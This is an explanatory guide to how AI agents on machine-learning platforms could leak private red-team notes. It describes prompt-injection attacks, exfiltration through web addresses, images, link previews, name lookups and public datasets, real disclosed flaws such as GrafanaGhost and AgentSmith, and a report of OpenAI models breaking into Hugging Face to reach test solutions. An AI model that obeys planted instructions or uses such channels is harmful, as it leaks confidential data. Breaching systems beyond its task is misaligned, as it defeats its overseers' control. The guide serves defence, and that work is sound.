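# Keeping AI agents from leaking private red-team notes out of machine-learning platforms

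## Red-team notes, the agents that read them, and how a leak happens

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out how someone hostile could make it misbehave. Teams record their attempts and the results in red-team notes, which contain attack prompts, transcripts of sessions in which an attack succeeded, unfixed weaknesses, and test items that no model should see before the test. Teams commonly keep these notes on machine-learning platforms (ML platforms), services that store datasets, experiment results and evaluation logs for people who build and test models.

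AI agents increasingly read these notes. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools as well as write text. A tool call is a request the agent makes to other software, such as fetching a page, querying a database or sending a message. An agent that can read the notes and also open a link can leak the notes outside the platform, either by following instructions an outsider planted in something it read or through carelessness, without any attacker. No published study appears to have tested exactly this situation. The available evidence comes from related systems, including office assistants, agents that read web pages or analyze security logs, and models that grade red-team results.

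### What the notes contain and what agents do with them

*GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, divides a red-team attempt into three parts: the objective (the violation the tester wants to cause), the attack surface (the interface or content through which the attack arrives) and the payload (the adversarial input). An attempt may be one payload or a long exchange in which each input depends on the model's last answer.

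A platform stores much more than the payload. The security company Dreadnode runs a platform for red teaming, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists what each finding on it contains: the attack prompt that worked best, the model's response, a severity grade, the strategy and rewordings used, and a link to the full trace. A trace is the stored record of what a model or agent read, wrote and called during one run. In the paper's case study, 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, left 573 findings on the platform, and automatic scoring marked 232 of them as critical.

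Teams use platforms partly because they have so many transcripts to manage. The UK government's AI Security Institute generates thousands in its tests, each the equivalent of dozens of pages, according to its post *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend a structured database in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, so that analysts can search and filter. Teams also want to reuse earlier work. Automated red-teaming methods improve by keeping what worked, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) lists what they keep: prompts, archives of attacks, strategies, toolboxes and whole attack programs. Much of this material can sit on general-purpose services. *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' transcript analysis tool, imports transcripts from Arize Phoenix, LangSmith, MLflow and W&B Weave.

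The simplest job for a model on such a platform is sorting transcripts. Evaluators run scanners, which are automated checks that look for a given pattern in a transcript. The examples in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* include refusals and signs that a model recognised it was being tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar tools to catch agents cheating on its evaluations, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains.

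A scanner that returns one label per transcript may need no tools, but other jobs require them. Dubois and colleagues describe agents that search a whole transcript database for patterns. Dreadnode's agent reads result files, writes a summary, uploads findings and traces, and fetches the best-scoring attack prompt when the operator asks for it. In related work, the software company Elastic has built an agent to triage vulnerability reports from outside researchers, and its first stage summarises the researcher's claims.

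### What a leak costs

Anyone who obtains a finding gets a working attack and a score for how well it works. If the developer has not yet fixed the weakness, it loses whatever extra time the red team's work had given it to do so. The leak can also put other models at risk, because some attacks transfer. Dheekonda and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimised attack strings carried over from one model family to another. Archives of strategies are more useful to a thief than single prompts, since they show how to make new attacks.

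The model's responses are also hazardous to leak, because the transcript of a successful attack contains text that the model should have refused to write. The Llama Scout findings include malicious code, self-harm instructions and a method for making an illegal drug. Such text varies widely in how dangerous it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges against 6,642 human labels, cites studies in which many apparent successes were invented or useless instructions. It also found that the judges did little better than chance on attack outputs, so a team cannot rely on its stored severity scores to tell which findings would do harm if leaked.

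A leak also spoils tests, because a test item measures something only while the models under test and the people who build them have not seen it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the effect of exposure in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (August 2025). They gave three search-using agents made by Perplexity the questions from three well-known benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those sources was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

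The agents found such copies on about 3% of questions, ranging from roughly 1% on SimpleQA to 4% for one agent on GPQA. In some logs the agent dropped its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found. The contaminated questions might have been easier to begin with, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The results were less clear on GPQA, where retrieving a copy did not improve accuracy overall and an effect appeared for one agent only after the block.

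The study used public benchmarks whose answers were already online, so it measures how exposure affects a test, not how private items leak. One finding does apply to private items, which is that owners have little control over where a test item goes once it gets out. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to the official copies and added canaries, unique markers that let others recognise the data elsewhere. The agents still found unrestricted copies uploaded by third parties, some of whom had removed the canaries.

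### Why an agent follows text it was only asked to read

Untrusted content is any text or image that someone outside the team could have written or altered, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something it should refuse. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

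Prompt injection works because a language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the team's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any fetched page. Developers add markers that label each part by its source, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority than text that a tool returns. But the model only learns this priority, and nothing in its design enforces it.

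In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activations which source it was attributing each token to. They trained the probes on identical passages under different markers, so that the probes could not rely on wording. Then they took a conversation that included a model's reasoning and labelled all of it as user text. The style of the reasoning passages outweighed the user label, and the probes still classed them as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct labels.

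Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probes measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, an agent had command-line access, a local file of secrets and the task of summarising a web page. Ordinary commands planted in the page succeeded 0 to 2% of the time for every model but one. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, 56 to 70% of attempts succeeded. The models came from OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 families, which newer systems have overtaken.

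More recent models still mix up sources when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit pasted text that was followed by a stray remark from the user. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 19.0%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut it to 2.0%, and adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers cut it to zero. These results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't test the markers against an attacker trying to defeat them.

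### Three conditions and a leak in five steps

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An agent that lacks any one of them cannot be used for this kind of theft. The third is easy to meet without noticing, because a tool that requests a web address, loads an image, or shows the user a link to click is enough. An outbound channel is any means by which the agent's actions become visible outside the platform, and exfiltration is moving private data through one to someone who should not have it.

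Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this happened, among them ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. More recently, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* covered attacks on those companies' agents through text on the code-sharing site GitHub. The case closest to a team's private workspace is from September 2025, when Notion, an application for shared documents, had just added agents. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* describes how a PDF with white text on a white background made a Notion agent collect a confidential client list and send it out in a web search.

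Moved to a red-team platform, the same theft would run like this:

1. An outsider puts instructions on a web page that a model under test is likely to fetch. When the test runs, the platform stores the page's text in the trace.
2. A member of the red team asks an agent to summarise the week's findings.
3. The agent makes the tool calls needed to load the traces, and the planted text enters its input along with the team's own notes.
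4. The agent follows the planted text as if the user had typed it, and gathers the list of unfixed weaknesses.
5. The agent makes one more tool call, say a web search or a page request, with the notes packed into the address. The outsider's server records the request.

The team member may still receive a good summary. An unbroken chain like this, from the notes through an agent to an outbound channel, is called a path. This path would have failed if the agent had lacked the tool it used in the last step.

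### Why the notes are themselves untrusted content

In most of the cases on Willison's list, the secrets and the attacker's text come from different places, so a team could at least try to keep them apart. Red-team notes combine the two, because they are private and quote at length text that people wrote to make models misbehave. An agent that opens them meets two of the three conditions at once.

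Some of that text comes from outsiders. Traces can include web pages that the model visited, answers from models that someone else trained, and attack prompts from public collections. If the queue accepts reports from strangers, as Elastic's does, an attacker can write to it directly. The red team wrote the rest, which can also be dangerous. A typical jailbreak prompt tries to elicit forbidden content, so an agent that fell for one would be more likely to write something unsuitable than to leak the notes. But people who test agents also write payloads that order an agent to send data out, and Dreadnode's toolkit includes scorers that check whether such orders worked. The next agent to read a stored payload of this kind could follow the order. Traces also preserve user requests and model reasoning word for word, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to mistake text in these styles for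 genuine requests or reasoning.

Experiments have shown that text under review can change the verdict of the model reviewing it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested models that grade answers as safe or harmful, using 100 answers from a jailbreak benchmark. WildGuard had been the most accurate of four specialised judges, but it passed every harmful answer as safe when harmless-sounding paragraphs were added before and after each one. A plain instruction inside the answer had little effect on those four judges. With the same kind of instruction, Selene Mini, a small general-purpose judge, went from missing 6% of harmful answers to missing 90%. It also marked 90% of the harmless answers as harmful, so the instruction disrupted its judgement more than it pushed it towards a particular verdict.

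An agent's summaries seem to be more vulnerable to planted text than its classifications. The best evidence comes from security logs, which, like red-team notes, record attacks. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic log entries and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini read them. A crude command to disregard earlier instructions never changed a classification. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict was far more effective. In 96% of 120 malicious entries, the summary left out the attack, played it down or called for no action. Three defences reduced that figure to between 27% and 75%. The test used one small, now old model without tools, so the planted text could distort a report but could not make the model send anything anywhere.

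Transcripts can distract the agent reading them from its task even without an attacker. While building a scanner for records of hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues found that it sometimes continued the exercise instead of grading it. They had to state in the prompt that its job was to grade.

A transcript can mislead an agent that reads it, but it is still an inference that the transcript could also make the agent leak it. Ye and colleagues showed that planted text can cause leaks using web pages, and the Notion case showed it with a PDF, but no experiment appears to have given an agent both a store of attack transcripts and an outbound tool. The inference is a small one, since only the source of the planted text differs. If it holds, a red team cannot protect its notes by keeping the agent away from untrusted content, because the notes are themselves untrusted content and the agent's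 job is to read them.

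## Listing every way out of the platform

A team that cannot keep planted text away from its agent has to examine the ways notes could leave the platform. Many of these are easy to miss because they are side effects. For example, a chat app that previews a link first sends a request to the link's server. Before switching an agent on, a team should map everything it connects to, and it should update the map whenever someone adds a tool.

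### Drawing the map

The map starts as four lists:

1. Everything the agent can read. This includes files, stored memory, the results its tools return and anything else its login can reach, which is often far more than the task needs.
2. Who could have written each of those items.
3. Every tool the agent can call, including tools that a product switches on by default.
4. Who outside the team can see the effect of each call. The owner of any server that receives a request belongs here, as well as anyone who gets a message.

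The team then draws lines from the notes to the agent, from the agent to each tool, and from each tool to the people on the fourth list. Any unbroken line from the notes to someone outside is a path out.

OpenAI uses a similar method for ChatGPT. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. Lecture slides from UT Austin list emails, pull requests, web pages, software dependencies and stale files as sources, and the command line, files, the network, GitHub and cloud services as sinks. The slides cover accidents as well as attacks, which suits a red team because its old notes may contain instructions that nobody meant to issue again.

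The model belongs on the second list. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attacker who gives an open model extra training and then shares it on a site like Hugging Face. When a conversation touches certain subjects, the altered model looks up the user's stored session memory and sends it out in requests that resemble ordinary document retrieval. This attack needs no planted text, so a red team that reads its notes with a downloaded model has to ask who trained it.

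The lists have to cover the agent's whole set of tools, since tools that are harmless alone can leak data when combined. Most tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They found 1,062 tools, spread over 27.2% of the servers, that could take in outside content, read private data or send data out. In their worked example, an agent searches social media and finds a post with planted instructions, then reads a local file of access keys and emails it to the attacker. Each of the three tools does its normal job, so a team that vetted them one at a time would approve all of them.

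In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. They searched 13,598 skills that had passed a marketplace's security review for chains in which one skill's output could drive another into a forbidden action. The 612 chains they found worked 79.2% of the time on average across three agent frameworks and three models. These include attacks that run hostile code as well as data thefts, so not all of them are leaks. One chain, which is close to a red team's situation, joined a skill that reads bug reports on the code site GitLab to a skill that installs and runs software. Text in a public report led the agent to run a project the attacker chose.

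Their rule for connecting two tools can also be applied by hand. They draw a line only if the agent can see the first tool's output, the agent can fill in the second tool's input, the data types fit, and the skills' own files support each of these claims. Cruder methods include too many false paths. With GLM-5.1, chains found by matching labels worked 16.5% of the time and chains from a plain graph 18.2%, compared with 85.6% for the full method. A map drawn by hand will probably include false paths too, but this is less serious than missing a real one, because a false path takes an afternoon to check and a missed one can let the notes leak.

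Software can do part of the listing. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's code and lists each agent's prompts, models, tools and memory, along with the other agents it can reach. It also finds places where text from a prompt could end up in a sensitive tool call. But an agent's code doesn't show what a chat app or website does with a message after it arrives, so someone still has to fill in the fourth list by hand.

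### Exits that work through a web address

The five-step leak described earlier ended with notes packed into a web address. An attacker needs no special software to collect them, because websites commonly log every address visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The page does not have to exist. Some well-known sites also forward visitors elsewhere, so the fourth list should record the final destination of each link as well as its original address.

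When an agent runs a search, the search company sees the whole query. The Notion agent described earlier sent a client list out this way. Some search tools also open pages, so other people may see the query too. OpenAI runs the same check on searches as on page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

An image in the agent's answer can leak notes without a click, unlike a link. An app that displays outside images has to request each one from its server, and if the agent has written notes into the image's address, the request delivers them.

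Link previews can leak data through ordinary links without a click as well. Willison (August 2024) relayed a warning about this from the security researcher Johann Rehberger in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Chat apps such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a message so that they can show a title and a picture. An attacker who controls what an agent posts can therefore have it write a link with private data in the address, and the chat app will request that address automatically.

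According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content is there. By default, they do this for messages posted by apps as well as by people. Slack says its preview robot reads as little of a page as it can and keeps the response for about 30 minutes, but neither measure protects the notes, because the first request has already sent the address to the site. Slack also loads images through its own servers to hide details such as the team's name from the site that hosts them, but the address can still contain whatever the agent wrote there.

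The risk depends on the app and its settings. The security company PromptArmor ran a public test in which people asked their agents to post a link and saw whether a preview request arrived. In the company's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, the agent OpenClaw was exposed when it used Telegram with the default settings, and one line in its configuration file turned the previews off. Slack now suggests that developers consider disabling previews for messages written by language models. Until a team disables them, even a chat channel with only colleagues in it belongs on the list of exits.

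An agent's answer may not reveal that it leaked data through an address. *Silent Egress* (2026) checked network traffic instead of the agent's text to judge whether data had left, and demonstrated leaks through tool calls that a check of the text would miss. A team can also use network traffic to complete its map of ways out. It can run the agent on ordinary tasks with harmless data, record every destination that receives a request, and add any that its lists lack.

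### Exits that post or publish

Email and direct messages deliver the text itself to the recipients. When the recipient is a group, the fourth list needs to include the group's members, because mailing lists and shared channels often include contractors, customers or guests.

A comment that an agent leaves on a private ML platform reaches the members of the project, but the same comment on a public bug report is visible to everyone, and the tracker may also email it to people who follow the report. An agent that triages and answers bug reports from strangers writes to outsiders as part of its normal work. Commits to a public code repository are also visible to everyone, and text deleted in a later commit remains in the history.

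Publishing a dataset moves the most data at once, and anyone can copy it before the team notices. A single setting often determines who can see it. In Hugging Face's Python library, the call that creates a repository has a visibility parameter, which an agent that writes its own code can set. If nobody sets it, the result depends on the organisation. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* says paying organisations can make new repositories public by default, private by default, or always private unless an administrator changes them. LangChain's *How to share or unshare a dataset publicly* cautions that a public link to a LangSmith dataset opens every row along with the experiments, runs and feedback attached to it, so a team that meant to share some test items could also publish the transcripts of the models that tried them.

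### Sandboxes, model providers and other agents

A code sandbox is an isolated computer on which an agent runs the programs it writes. If the sandbox has open internet access, any program in it can send data anywhere, including through all the exits described above. Teams that close the network often leave an opening for installing software. The sandbox requests each package by name from a package registry or a local copy called a mirror. The agent chooses the name, so it can put other text there, which the registry's operator can read. If a mirror forwards unknown names to a public registry, that registry's operator can read them too.

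Name lookups are even easier to overlook. Before a program connects to a website, it asks a name server to translate the site's name into a numeric address. The name server usually forwards the request to a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a name can therefore read text the agent puts at the front of it, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow.

When another company hosts the agent's model, that company receives everything the agent reads. Grafana, whose Tempo software stores traces, warns that its MCP server may pass tracing data to a model provider and tells users to consider their own policies first. Some providers also receive a key. Weights & Biases (W&B), a platform for recording experiments and traces, instructs users of one OpenAI service to pass a W&B key to OpenAI, whose servers then make the queries. This exit is less dangerous than a web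 fetch because an attacker normally cannot direct notes to a model provider and then collect them. The team still has to decide whether its contract with the provider covers notes about unfixed weaknesses.

Logging an agent's run copies every note the agent opened into the trace. If the team uses an outside logging service, the notes go there too, where different people may have access. On Langfuse, a platform for tracing and evaluating model applications, only project members can see a trace by default. But Langfuse's *Trace URLs* shows how to make the current trace public with a single line of code, so anyone can open it without logging in.

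A tool that someone else runs is a way out of the platform, even if it only does arithmetic, because its owner receives whatever the agent passes to it. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies an attacker who exploits this by publishing a tool. Before release, the attacker tests the tool on a private copy of the target agent to see whether the agent picks it and what data it supplies. The attacker does not need to know which model the victims use.

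If the reading agent can pass text to a second agent, the lines on the map have to continue through that agent's tools to whoever can see their effects. The agents don't have to exchange messages directly. An agent that can only write comments on the platform still has a path out if an agent with web access reads them. For the same reason, Li and colleagues include files in a shared workspace among the outputs that can link two skills.

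### What the platforms' connectors allow

The platforms that store red-team notes now publish their own MCP servers, called connectors here. The table below draws on documentation from Hugging Face, W&B, MLflow and Langfuse, and on *LangSmith Remote MCP* by LangChain, which makes LangSmith.

| Platform | What an agent can read | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models, datasets, papers and community apps | If the user adds the tools: new repositories and their files, jobs, sandboxes | The user's choice of tools |
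| W&B | Runs, full traces, evaluations, stored models and datasets | Reports and analysis runs | The reach of the API key |
| MLflow | Traces, runs and experiments | Tags, feedback, experiments and runs; it can also delete traces | A choice of tool categories |
| LangSmith | Conversations, traces, prompts, datasets and experiments | Datasets, examples and experiments, judging by the tools' names | The permissions of the user or key |
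| Langfuse | Trace steps, comments, scores, datasets, prompts and media | Comments, scores, datasets and prompts | A key for one project; an allowlist of tools |

Most of these connectors can write data as soon as someone installs them. Langfuse makes its read and write tools available together, so a team that wants read-only access has to set up an allowlist of the tools the agent may call. MLflow offers 26 tools by default and 45 at most. A setting can limit them by subject, such as traces or runs, but the trace tools include deletion. One default tool evaluates traces, and if a model hosted elsewhere does the scoring, evaluating the notes would send them to that model's provider.

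Narrowing the connector does not help if the agent can reach the platform another way. *Langfuse MCP* (Bachem, 2026) recommends a command-line program for agents that have a sandbox, because it lets them filter data before reading it. An agent with that program and a key with write access could make the same changes as the write tools that the allowlist removed.

The login's permissions matter more than the number of tools. LangChain gives a session the permissions of the user who logs in, so an agent that a senior researcher connects can read whatever that researcher can. W&B's connector has a tool that lists the teams and accounts a key can reach, which is a quick way to begin the first list. Each Langfuse key covers a single project, which makes it easier to keep an agent away from the red team's data.

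Tools that read data can also bring in text written by outsiders. LangChain's *LangSmith MCP Server* lists fetching all public prompts as an example request, and strangers can write public prompts. Hugging Face's connector searches models, datasets and papers that anyone can upload.

The tool lists from W&B, LangSmith and Langfuse include nothing that creates a public link. An agent with one of these connectors and no other tool would write its output to places that, in a private project, only colleagues can see. People can still make some of that output public. Anyone with the link can read a shared LangSmith trace without an account, according to LangChain's *Manage a trace*, and the same is true of a W&B report once someone copies its "magic link", according to W&B's *Who can edit and share reports?*. An agent that can operate a browser while logged in as a team member could press the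 same share buttons. W&B reports also accept Markdown, which allows links and images, so an agent could put notes in a web address inside a report. The notes would leave the platform when a colleague clicked the link or, if the page loads outside images, when a colleague opened the report. A team should test whether the report page loads them.

W&B's connector has a less obvious way out, a tool that sends the agent's questions to a search of W&B's documentation. The tool is on by default. If a team runs W&B on its own servers to keep data inside, these questions could still carry text out, though only to W&B or to whichever search service the team has configured.

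Hugging Face's connector gives an agent the most ways out. Besides creating repositories, it can call community apps, which other users build and host. With a setting called Dynamic Spaces, the agent can find and use these apps during a task without anyone adding them first. The third list then has no fixed length, and any app's owner could see what the agent sends to that app.

Documentation alone is not enough to complete the list. One LangSmith tool is named for pushing prompts to the platform, but a copy of the project's README on the directory Glama describes it as "documentation-only", meaning it explains how to push a prompt without changing anything. A team should call each tool once with harmless data and check what changes.

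### An example with nine combinations

A hypothetical team keeps 400 red-team notes of about 600 characters each, or 240,000 characters in all. One agent reads the notes and public bug reports to match new reports to known weaknesses. The agent can fetch web pages, post to a team chat that previews links, and publish datasets. It has no code sandbox, and the team trusts the company that provides the agent's model.

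Planted instructions could reach the agent through bug reports, web pages or the notes themselves. The agent could then leak the notes in three ways. A page fetch could expose them to the server's owner, a chat message to the owner of any site whose link the chat previews, and a public dataset to everyone. Any source of instructions could be combined with any of these exits, which makes nine combinations.

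| Change | Sources of planted text | Exits | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Notes, reports, web pages | Web fetch, chat, datasets | 9 |
| Remove web fetch | Notes, reports | Chat, datasets | 4 |
| Remove reports and web pages | Notes | Chat, datasets | 2 |
| Remove all three exits | Notes, reports | None | 0 |

Web fetch is both an exit and a source of planted instructions, so removing it eliminates five of the nine combinations. Removing the reports as well leaves the notes as the only source. The agent has to read the notes to do its job, so the team cannot get below two combinations without removing exits. In the last row, planted text in the notes or reports can still distort a summary, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

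Adding a code sandbox with open internet access would give each of the three sources a fourth exit, raising the number of combinations from nine to twelve. The sandbox could also fetch web pages, so a team that removed web fetch but kept the sandbox would gain very little.

The exits differ in how much they can carry. If a web address holds 2,000 characters, one link in a chat message could carry three whole notes, and 120 links could carry all 400. A single public dataset could also hold all of them. Low-capacity exits still matter, because a single note can describe an unfixed weakness.

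The count helps a team check that it has looked everywhere, but it does not measure risk. Going from nine combinations to four does not reduce the danger in proportion, because an attacker needs only one that works. The count also leaves out mistakes, since an agent can put a note into a web request or publish the wrong file without any planted text. Each exit can therefore leak notes even if every source is trustworthy, and only the last change in the table closes all the exits.

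## Leaks found in platforms that store traces and test data

Security researchers have found several of these exits in real products that store logs, traces, prompts or test items. In most cases they reported the flaw privately and the owner fixed it, but two of the cases below were actual break-ins. None involved an agent whose job was to read red-team notes, but the stored material was similar, and most involved a connection that a team could check before setting up such an agent.

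### Images that carry data out

Grafana is a monitoring platform with a built-in AI assistant, and companies use it to track financial figures, server health and customer records. In April 2026, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Grafana that it named GrafanaGhost. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, an attacker without a Grafana account could use the platform's logs to feed instructions to the assistant. The instructions told the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server and include private data in the image's address, so loading the image sent the data to that server.

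Grafana had protections against this, but Noma bypassed them. The platform blocked images from outside sites, but its check treated one kind of external address as internal. The assistant's model refused the planted instructions at first, until the researchers found wording that it treated as a genuine request. In SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, Noma describes the result as "automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction". Noma also argued that a security team would not have noticed the leak because it looked like ordinary dashboard activity.

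Grafana disputes much of this. Joe McManus, its chief information security officer, agreed that Noma had found a problem in the software that displays images, and said that Grafana had patched it quickly. But he denied that the attack could run silently or without a user's help. He said the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reprints his full statement, in which he also said that there was no reasonable way to trigger an exploit, no evidence that anyone had done so, and no leak from Grafana Cloud, the version that Grafana hosts. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and that users saw no warning.

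Noma and Grafana disagree partly about wording. The attack runs while someone is browsing logs, and by "zero user interaction" Noma means that this person does nothing unusual. Grafana says the person must overrule a warning several times. The press coverage includes no independent test that would settle the question.

Whether the leak needs a user's help matters less for a red team than for most Grafana customers. Red-team logs are full of malicious instructions, so an assistant that warned about them would do so on nearly every transcript, and people would soon stop reading the warnings. If an agent works through transcripts overnight, nobody is there to read the warnings. A team should therefore assume that the leak would need no help from a user, and block outside images on any page that displays an agent's answers.

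Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the practical danger depends on whether the AI features are on, whether the company restricts outgoing traffic, and how it handles outside data. According to CyberScoop, the user's browser requested the image, so a firewall around the Grafana server alone would probably not have stopped the request.

A leak of this kind can also happen later, when someone reviews the record. OpenAI stores the conversations that developers' apps hold with its models, and developers can read them in a log viewer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a test on a mock tool the company built for checking bank customers' identities. The tool combined personal data with text from the web, and PromptArmor had planted instructions in one of the tool's six sources. The model wrote an answer containing an image with the customer's details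 in its web address. A second model screened the answer and blocked it, so the app never displayed it, but the screening also flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the conversation, the log viewer loaded the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

The app's own defence worked, but the data leaked when another program later displayed the same text without that defence. A plain-text viewer would not have loaded the image. Red teams are unusually exposed to this kind of leak because much of their work involves opening suspicious transcripts. They need to check every page where anyone reads stored output, including the ML platform's own transcript viewer.

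PromptArmor reported the problem in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which sorts vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the report in December as not applicable. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI reopened the report on January 22, 2026 and said a fix was under way. PromptArmor showed the leak only in its own app and names no real victims. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes an earlier flaw of the same kind, an image leak that Microsoft closed in 2023 in a page where developers try out models.

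### Shared agents that pass data to a stranger's server

LangSmith's public Prompt Hub lets users share prompts and ready-made agents. Each shared agent includes a setting that determines which server runs its model. In 2024 Noma Security found that an outsider could publish an agent with this setting pointed at the outsider's own server, a flaw Noma named AgentSmith. Anyone who tried the agent would unknowingly send everything through that server. According to The Hacker News (2025), the outsider could capture prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and the keys to users' OpenAI accounts.

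The flaw exposed whatever people typed or uploaded while using the shared agent, but not the traces already stored on LangSmith. The leak continued if they copied the agent into their company's workspace. A red team that tried such an agent on a few of its attack prompts would have sent them to the outsider's server, which could also alter the model's answers before returning them. Noma warned that attackers might also use a stolen key to reach datasets that the company had uploaded to OpenAI.

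None of these leaks required a model to follow planted instructions. The untrusted input was a setting, so a model that fully resisted prompt injection would have leaked just as much.

Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on November 6. Users who copy an agent with a custom server now see a warning, and the agent's page carries a permanent banner. According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Noma rated it 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. LangChain stressed that it could have affected only people who chose to use a malicious public prompt, "a small subset of our user base", according to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*. Both can be right, because the scale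 measures how easy and how harmful an attack is, not how many people it reaches.

In May 2026 a similar weakness became public in LangSmith's SDK, the code library programs use to communicate with the platform. When a program fetched a public prompt, the library did not adequately distinguish it from one belonging to the program's own organisation, and loaded whatever model settings the prompt contained (CraftedSignal, 2026). According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, a hostile prompt could redirect the program's requests to an outsider, along with any documents and account keys they included.

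This version is closer to an agent's situation, because a program fetches the prompt and no one sees a banner first. A team that lets an agent fetch public prompts through the LangSmith connector should check how its software handles the settings that come with them.

### Leaks that needed no agent

In December 2025, Miggo Security reported a flaw that let an outsider take over a LangSmith account. Part of LangSmith lets developers choose which server a page gets its data from, and LangSmith did not check that choice. If a logged-in user opened a hostile web page, that page could make the browser send the user's login token to the outsider's server. The outsider then had five minutes to use the token before it expired.

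With the token, an outsider could open whatever the user could, including the trace history, and could also change settings or delete projects. According to Miggo, recorded tool calls can contain database queries, customer records and source code. LangSmith can mask some inputs and outputs, but traces often keep the raw details because developers need them to find faults. A script could download all 400 notes in the earlier example in seconds, so five minutes is plenty of time to copy a red team's traces.

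No agent was involved in this, so removing an agent's tools would not have helped. Giving each account access to less data would have, because a stolen token opens only what its owner can see. Miggo also recommends removing sensitive data from traces before they reach the platform. A red team can remove keys and customer details, but it can hardly remove the attack prompts, which are the reason for keeping the traces.

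LangChain fixed the flaw by accepting only servers listed in advance in the account's settings. Miggo gives both December 15 and December 20 as the date of the fix for the hosted service. Companies that run LangSmith on their own servers had to install a patch released on December 20. Running the platform in-house therefore did not protect teams from this flaw and could have left them exposed for longer. LangChain's advisory of January 7, 2026 reported no evidence of exploitation.

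Another LangSmith flaw let outsiders receive traces. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) explains that LangSmith's library can continue one trace across several programs, using information that arrives with each web request. An outsider could include their own destination in a request, and the library would send trace data there. The entry in OSV (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and describes the fix, which discards any destination or key that arrives this way. The danger was greatest for programs that accept requests from strangers, so a test system that only colleagues can reach would have been much safer than a public demonstration of the model under test.

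Hackers also break into the platforms. In May 2026, Braintrust, which runs a platform for evaluating AI systems, urged its customers to replace the keys they had stored with it. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that intruders had entered one of Braintrust's cloud accounts. The keys give access to customers' accounts with model providers, so the breach could affect those accounts too.

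In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face and reached the database that held the test's solutions, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Private test material is therefore worth stealing, but a team cannot prevent an intrusion like this by restricting the access it gives its own agent.

### Which connection would have broken each path

The table sorts the cases by the connection that, if someone had closed it, would have stopped the data from leaving.

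| Connection to close | Case | What could leave | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
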